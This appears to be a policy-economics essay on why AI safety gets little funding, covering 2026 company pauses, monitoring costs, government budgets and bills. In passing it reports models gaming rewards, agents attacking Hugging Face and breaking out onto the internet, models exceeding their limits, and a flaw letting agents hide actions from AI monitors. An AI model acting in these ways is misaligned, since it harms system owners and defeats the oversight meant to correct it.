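- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
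- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will match their safety and delay its own work if necessary, even without a lead.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it has dropped its obligation to do so.

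Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits what economists call an assurance game, in which a company prefers to hold back when everyone else does, rather than the prisoner's dilemma Jones describes. An assurance game is easier to solve because reliable information about rivals may be enough, whereas a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties for cheating. But the promise is still untested, because Anthropic would first need strong evidence about every competitor.

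Anthropic also changed its policy because parts of the promise would have been hard to keep even without competitors. In its explanation of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

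Anthropic adopted the cheaper safeguards on its own but backed out of a commitment that might have become very expensive, much as the liability models predict. Since May 2025 it has run filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy.

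Anthropic left a gap even in a precaution it could afford. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover a large body of contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The article relies on Anthropic's own risk report, published in August.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

Most of the cases in this table come from the companies' own posts, mainly Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

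| When | Company | What it gave up | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | About a month of changes to its training environments | Flawed environments arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Work by about 150 product engineers, and most new features | Fear of theft, and rapid growth in its own use of AI agents |
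| July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and a longer delay to its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was dangerous |
| July and August | Anthropic | Several weeks of higher-risk training, and some outside tests | Three cases in which its models entered real computer systems |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model that got onto the internet |
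| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its limits |
| November | Anthropic | At least six weeks before its next big training run | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI's response in the summer was the most sudden. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Separately, it had found signs that its next model, Astra, could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance, so it slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading laboratory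 had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a danger.

The delays lasted weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had restarted its largest run on 28 August and considered Astra safe enough to release. OpenAI also had competition in mind when it announced the August pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar development outside the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic was pausing some training at about the same time, so each company had less to lose by stopping.

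The incidents of July and September fit the prediction that small accidents will make developers spend on containment. Neither company's post cites a legal duty to pause, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. But politicians were paying attention, and Rep. Casar's office sent a letter criticising Anthropic because its earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. It is impossible to tell how much of the companies' caution came from fear of liability rather than concern about the danger.

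The same letter points out that Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure therefore helped reveal a danger at a competitor, the kind of external benefit that companies have little commercial reason to provide.

Anthropic moved its 150 engineers before any of this became known. The programme, which covered security, reliability and privacy, began in early April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic's main reasons were that well-equipped attackers might want to steal Mythos and that its own use of AI agents had outgrown its controls. Stolen models could help criminals or hostile states, so the work probably reduced catastrophic risk, but any company would protect property that valuable. The freeze on training environments also had a commercial side, because a model that has learned to cheat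 is a worse product. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, including some that rewarded models for cheating.

It is harder to tell how much OpenAI gave up for safety when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. But business customers would also hesitate to use an agent that ignored its limits, so OpenAI may have given up little by holding it back.

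### A delay without an accident

The November delay is the best evidence against a simple race model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied any link to a safety incident and said the next model needed stronger safeguards. He also said the company would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its security progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

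In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. By December, both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed down alone for weeks at a time. Neither had shown that it would slow down for a year, or if a competitor were about to overtake it.

It is also unclear whether the November delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic had raised 81.3 billion dollars by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so it had little immediate need for money. The longer Chinese edition of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, cites an argument by Semafor's Reed Albergotti that slowing down benefits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last and investors can more easily see a path to profit if the companies stop spending billions on an endless race.

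Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement, adding roughly 265 billion dollars to the company's value. A broker recommended the shares and the company joined an MSCI stock index on the same day, so the delay may not have caused any of the rise. Still, investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster, as they might have if they thought the first company to reach the next level would take the whole market.

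### How much of this paid for safety research

A pause does not by itself fund research. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and halts half of it for two weeks, it forgoes about $190 million worth of work. Safety research gains only if the company gives it the idle chips and staff. Gan notes that Amodei has argued for using the time gained from a slowdown in this way. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August and moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first.

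OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor what its models do in training and testing. In its August post, it estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If those models cost 2 billion dollars a year to run, monitoring would cost 400 million, nearly three-quarters of what specialised donors gave to AI safety in 2025. Spending estimates based on the number of safety researchers leave out this cost. But much of it is a running cost of using dangerous models, which grows as companies use them more and doesn't necessarily help researchers learn how to align stronger ones.

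Moving staff costs much less. The high count of spending assumes 600,000 dollars a year for each company safety employee. At that rate, 150 engineers working for three months would cost about 22 million dollars. The November changes could add more. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety-related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If 150 people stayed in their new jobs, safety spending would rise by about 90 million dollars a year, a sixth of what donors gave in 2025.

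These amounts are worth counting only if the companies describe their work accurately, and outsiders have been able to check very little of it. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from their own review earlier that year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

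A company can also be honest about risks and still misjudge them. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. A company has no reason to pause for a problem it can't detect, so the pauses of 2026 show how companies respond to dangers they can see, not to the dangers they can't see yet, which the Superalignment team was working on.

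### Calls for a joint slowdown

Many people in the industry want an agreement that would slow everyone down. In July 2026, employees of leading laboratories called for one in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and the company has since asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed with it, and Elon Musk expressed support. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

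Amodei went further in his November essay and argued that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed, for instance, making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Altman and Brockman responded by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. They did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

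These statements fit the race models, in which each company would like to slow down if its rivals had to do the same. But a market leader could make the same proposals to protect itself from rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is taking place in front of a wary public. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies that have, or are close to having, the most powerful models. He leaves the exact threshold to regulators, and it will determine whether smaller competitors have to comply.

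Other industry leaders disagree that a joint slowdown is needed. ETV Bharat reported that in September Mark Zuckerberg implied it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If he is right, companies can be trusted to hold back separately when they see a danger, and there is less of a market failure to correct. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic support his view where the danger is visible, but they don't help with research that becomes useful only years later, which is where OpenAI's pledge fell short. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also rejects the case for slowing down, though AI developers would buy fewer of his company's chips in a slowdown.

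The law may hinder a private agreement. If competitors agreed to develop their products more slowly, courts could treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Companies that sincerely wanted to cooperate might therefore keep racing for fear of prosecution, in which case governments would be partly to blame for the market failure.

No one can observe how these companies would behave without rivals. The closest test would be to slow every leading developer by law and see whether they then gave safety more of their computing power and staff. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress to pass such a law.

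## Public and philanthropic money: why it has not closed the gap

Market failure can explain why companies spend too little on AI safety, but governments exist partly to pay for public goods, and a large country need not wait for others to join in. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, safety research would pay for itself in American lives alone even if it lowered the risk only slightly. Yet the federal centre that tests advanced AI models received 10 million dollars in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice.)

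### Free riding between countries

A safer world benefits every country, so each would like the others to pay for it. This matters less for countries with a larger share of the world's income. Americans earn about a quarter of it. If each country values its citizens' lives in proportion to their incomes, a dollar of research worth 8 dollars to the world is worth about 2 dollars to the United States, which should therefore spend it. A self-interested American government would keep spending until the last dollar brought the world only about 4 dollars in benefits. Denmark, with less than half a percent of world income, would stop spending when the last dollar still brought the world more than 200 dollars.

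Free riding should therefore make large countries pay too little and small ones almost nothing. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found roughly this pattern in 1960s NATO, where larger members spent a greater share of their income on defence.

In AI safety the pattern is reversed. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the British institute's budget at around 80 million dollars a year and the American centre's at about an eighth of that. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends roughly 60 times as much relative to its income. To match that, the United States would have to spend about 640 million dollars a year. The National Science Foundation's safety grants added only about 10 million in 2024, so something other than free riding must be holding American spending down.

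### Doubt, elections and the lack of a disaster

Officials may think the danger is small. No survey covers the people who write budgets, so we can only infer what they believe. Donald Trump has opposed binding rules for AI, but the centre's budget was also 10 million dollars in fiscal 2024 under Joe Biden, whose administration created the centre. In July 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

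Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, told the same hearing that the centre would eventually need close to 100 million dollars a year. His bill provides 20 million. He had proposed raising this to 100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's leading Democrat said she would have supported the amendment, but the committee settled on 20 million.

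Politicians also have little to gain from preventing a disaster that voters have never seen. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness saved about 15 dollars in later damage. Members of the House face an election every two years, while safety research may take much longer to produce results.

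The timing of political interest in AI fits this explanation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, wants far stricter rules, so he is not neutral. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports growing interest. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll asked about both subjects together, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophe.

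Governments sometimes pay before anything has gone wrong. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* recounts how the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter, later the US defence secretary, and his co-authors presented their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn recalled building a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. The resulting law provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

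Congress voted for the money before any stolen bomb had gone off, but nobody doubted that the weapons existed, and anyone could understand what dismantling one meant. By contrast, legislators who fund AI safety research have to take both the danger and the remedy largely on trust.

### The "Paradox of Doom"

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to expect extinction may become less willing to invest in preventing it, because they care less about a future they don't think they will see.

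In the model, a person dies in any given year with probability m, and humanity dies out with probability M. A purely selfish person gives each year's consumption (1 − M)(1 − m) times the weight of the year before, so the two dangers count equally. A person who cares about his family line multiplies this factor by 1 + b, where b is the birth rate. If births replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, and only 1 − M remains, because children can make up for a person's own death but not for extinction.

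If people raise their estimate of M, they all become more impatient, however much they care about their descendants, and invest less in anything whose benefits come later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it, and they offer this as a reason for low spending on climate change, pandemics and AI. People who dismiss the risk because it has never materialised also have no reason to spend money on preventing it, and they spend nothing.

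Growiec and Prettner make one large exception, for measures that people trust to lower the risk. Their paper derives discount rates without modelling the decision to spend, so it doesn't explore this exception. The table below covers a simple case in which every year brings the same welfare and people discount the future by 3 percent a year for reasons other than extinction. The last two columns show how many days of present welfare a permanent cut in the yearly risk is worth.

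| Yearly risk of extinction | Weight on a benefit 30 years away | Cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points | Cutting the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 38 days | 38 days |
| 1% | 30% | 23 days | 234 days |
| 3% | 17% | 10 days | 320 days |
| 10% | 2% | 2 days | 234 days |

As the paradox implies, reducing the risk by a fixed amount is worth less as the danger grows. But research that reduces the risk by a tenth is worth six times as much when the yearly risk is 1 percent as when it is 0.1 percent. Its value starts to fall only above 3 percent a year, at which point extinction would be more likely than not within about 23 years. The low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, a 10 percent risk within a decade, is only about 1 percent a year.

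The paradox is therefore better at explaining why someone who fears AI might stop saving for retirement than why the AI safety budget is small. It applies best to people who fear AI and believe nothing can be done about it. In Congress, interest in AI safety grew in 2026 as alarm grew, the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

### Agencies, lobbyists and China

An agency can spend money well only if it employs people who know what to buy. Kratsios told the House committee that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

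At 250,000 dollars per person, 10 million dollars pays for 40 people. A budget of 100 million would pay for 400, equal to two-thirds of the technical safety researchers that the 2025 headcount found worldwide. Having so few researchers to hire is a good reason not to multiply the budget by ten in a single year, but it can't explain three years without an increase. The British institute also competes with AI companies for experts, and its budget is eight times as large. A government can also give universities grants or pay for their computing power without hiring many experts of its own.

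Industry lobbying is a more convincing explanation for weak rules than for small research budgets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months over export rules before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau et al.). But OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. Developers have little reason to oppose public research, since taxpayers fund it and every developer can use the results.

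Competition with China also affects rules more than research. A country that slows its own AI companies bears all the losses, in business and perhaps in military power, while the rest of the world shares the benefit. These losses are much larger than the cost of a research programme, so free riding is a serious problem. Open Philanthropy has worried that tighter rules in America and Europe could shift AI development to states with lower safety standards. Governments can still pay for research, which need not slow anyone down.

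Rivalry influences which AI spending comes first. The administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes 46 billion dollars for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that in July the government pledged 5 billion dollars for the use of AI in science, even though total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The bill described in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give 414 million dollars to the bureau that keeps sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The 46 billion is only a request, and data centres cost far more than researchers. Still, with sums like these under discussion, a general reluctance to spend public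 money on AI can't explain why a testing centre would get only 10 million dollars.

### Budgets for other rare catastrophes

Governments also neglect other dangers, such as pandemics. Federal grants that help American states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, the year Covid-19 arrived. By 2023, after the disease had killed more than a million Americans, the grants had recovered only to about $735 million. The Biden administration asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics and biological threats, but Congress did not provide it. Congress had already spent trillions on relief, a pattern broadly consistent with Healy and Malhotra's study.

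Asteroid defence has been more successful at attracting public money. NASA's budget for finding and deflecting asteroids grew from about $4 million in 2009 to around $150 million in 2019. The closest thing to a disaster in those years was a meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring about 1,500 people but killing nobody. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left, so Congress can see what its spending achieves.

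The next table compares federal spending on each risk with the size of that risk. The risk estimates for pandemics, nuclear war and AI are Toby Ord's, which Shulman and Thornley also rely on, and the estimate for asteroids is Chevalier's. The nuclear budget is roughly what the Department of Energy spends on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials.

| Danger | Risk over a century | US federal spending per year | Spending per percentage point of risk |
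|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | 0.024% | $150M | $6bn |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | $2bn | $400M |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | $735M | $245M |
| AI | 10% | $10M | $1M |

These budgets correspond only roughly to the risks. Health grants also prepare states for hurricanes and ordinary epidemics, and the nuclear money is partly meant to keep bombs from terrorists. Ord's estimate for AI is the most speculative of the four. But even with the superforecasters' much lower estimate of about 0.5 percent over a century, AI safety gets only 20 million dollars per percentage point of risk, less than a tenth of the figure for pandemics. Adding the National Science Foundation's grants would at most double the AI figure. Governments typically underspend on preventing rare disasters, and AI safety is an extreme case.

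### What dependence on a few donors did to the field

Philanthropists were the main source of money in 2020 because few other institutions were planning for long-term risks from AI. Open Philanthropy wrote around the end of that year that relatively few people working on AI policy shared its focus on the most extreme outcomes. It found this understandable because the dangers were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and might be impossible to tackle until later. A foundation funded mainly by two donors can support such speculative work more easily than an agency that must justify each grant to a legislature. Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

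Relying on so few donors made the field fragile. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund was giving money to AI safety faster than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. When FTX collapsed, organisations that had expected further grants had to look elsewhere, although neither the danger from AI nor the quality of the research had changed. Some had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to return almost $27 million to the bankrupt company's estate.

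Open Philanthropy became even more important after the collapse. It supplied about 72 percent of donors' money in 2024 and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, about 73 percent in 2025. Researchers whose ideas its staff disliked had few other sources of funding. In early 2024, senior people in the field thought that opportunities had multiplied while donors had less to give, and they were keen to find donors independent of Open Philanthropy.

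Coefficient's share should fall to about 56 percent in 2026 as Longview and the OpenAI Foundation give more. That would make the field less dependent on one foundation's judgement. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models many safety researchers study, so its money would make the field more dependent on a funder with a financial interest in the results.

Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that its yearly spending on AI policy depended on how much staff time it had and which opportunities it happened to find. It made two of the grants on its list in 2019 and 17 in 2020, though these counts don't show how much money it gave. It was also often unsure whether achieving a goal would make the world safer or more dangerous, a problem it calls "sign uncertainty".

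In Open Philanthropy's own example, a 1 million dollar grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at 25,000 dollars each. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to 50,000 dollars. Open Philanthropy met this problem more often in policy work than in technical research. Such uncertainty may lead even a donor who is very worried about AI to hold back money, which is consistent with the view that doubt about effectiveness keeps budgets small. Coefficient's plan to give 1 billion dollars in 2026 suggests that the doubt has weakened, or that the foundation now accepts less certain projects.

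Philanthropy could not supply the largest sums under debate. One percent of American GDP is about half of everything Americans gave to charity in 2024. Donors may achieve more by funding work that persuades governments to act, as the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations did in 1991.

### Which proposals would pay for research

In the most direct attempt to raise research spending, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that public funders and large technology companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A third of the 5 billion dollars that the United States has pledged for AI in science would be nearly 1.7 billion, almost as much as specialised donors expect to give in 2026. The target remains a request, and a regulator would struggle to enforce it because companies could meet much of it by relabelling product work as safety.

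Recent bills in Congress would mostly impose duties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, let the testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

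Safety standards could raise research spending without government funding, but only if existing methods can't meet them. If a company can't release a model until the model meets such a standard, research that previously had no commercial value becomes very valuable to the company.

Audits give companies a weaker reason to pay for research, because an auditor checks existing safeguards and doesn't invent new ones. This applies to Illinois' audit law and to a draft federal bill. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the bill would require the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules.

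The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker because it is voluntary. The companies that signed it promised to police themselves, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to the Associated Press. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it raise research spending? |
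|---|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Request by researchers | Yes, if companies and governments complied |
| Obernolte's bill for the testing centre | Approved in committee | Slightly, since the centre mainly tests models |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Indirectly, if its standards are demanding |
| MONITOR Act, which would license advanced models | Introduced | Indirectly, if licences are hard to get |
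| FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal standards | Revised bill | Probably little |
| Illinois' audit law | Passed | Probably little |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Probably little |

Compulsory rules also depend on public money, because somebody has to enforce them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. If the agency had too few reviewers, the law would delay releases by up to two months without the models being reviewed.

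New federal money is most likely to come from a budget increase for the testing centre. Obernolte's bill would set the centre's budget at 20 million dollars, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Wiblin suggests attaching the funding to legislation that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because a president finds such bills hard to veto. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. From January the Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so they will still need Republican votes. Any bill that has not passed by January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
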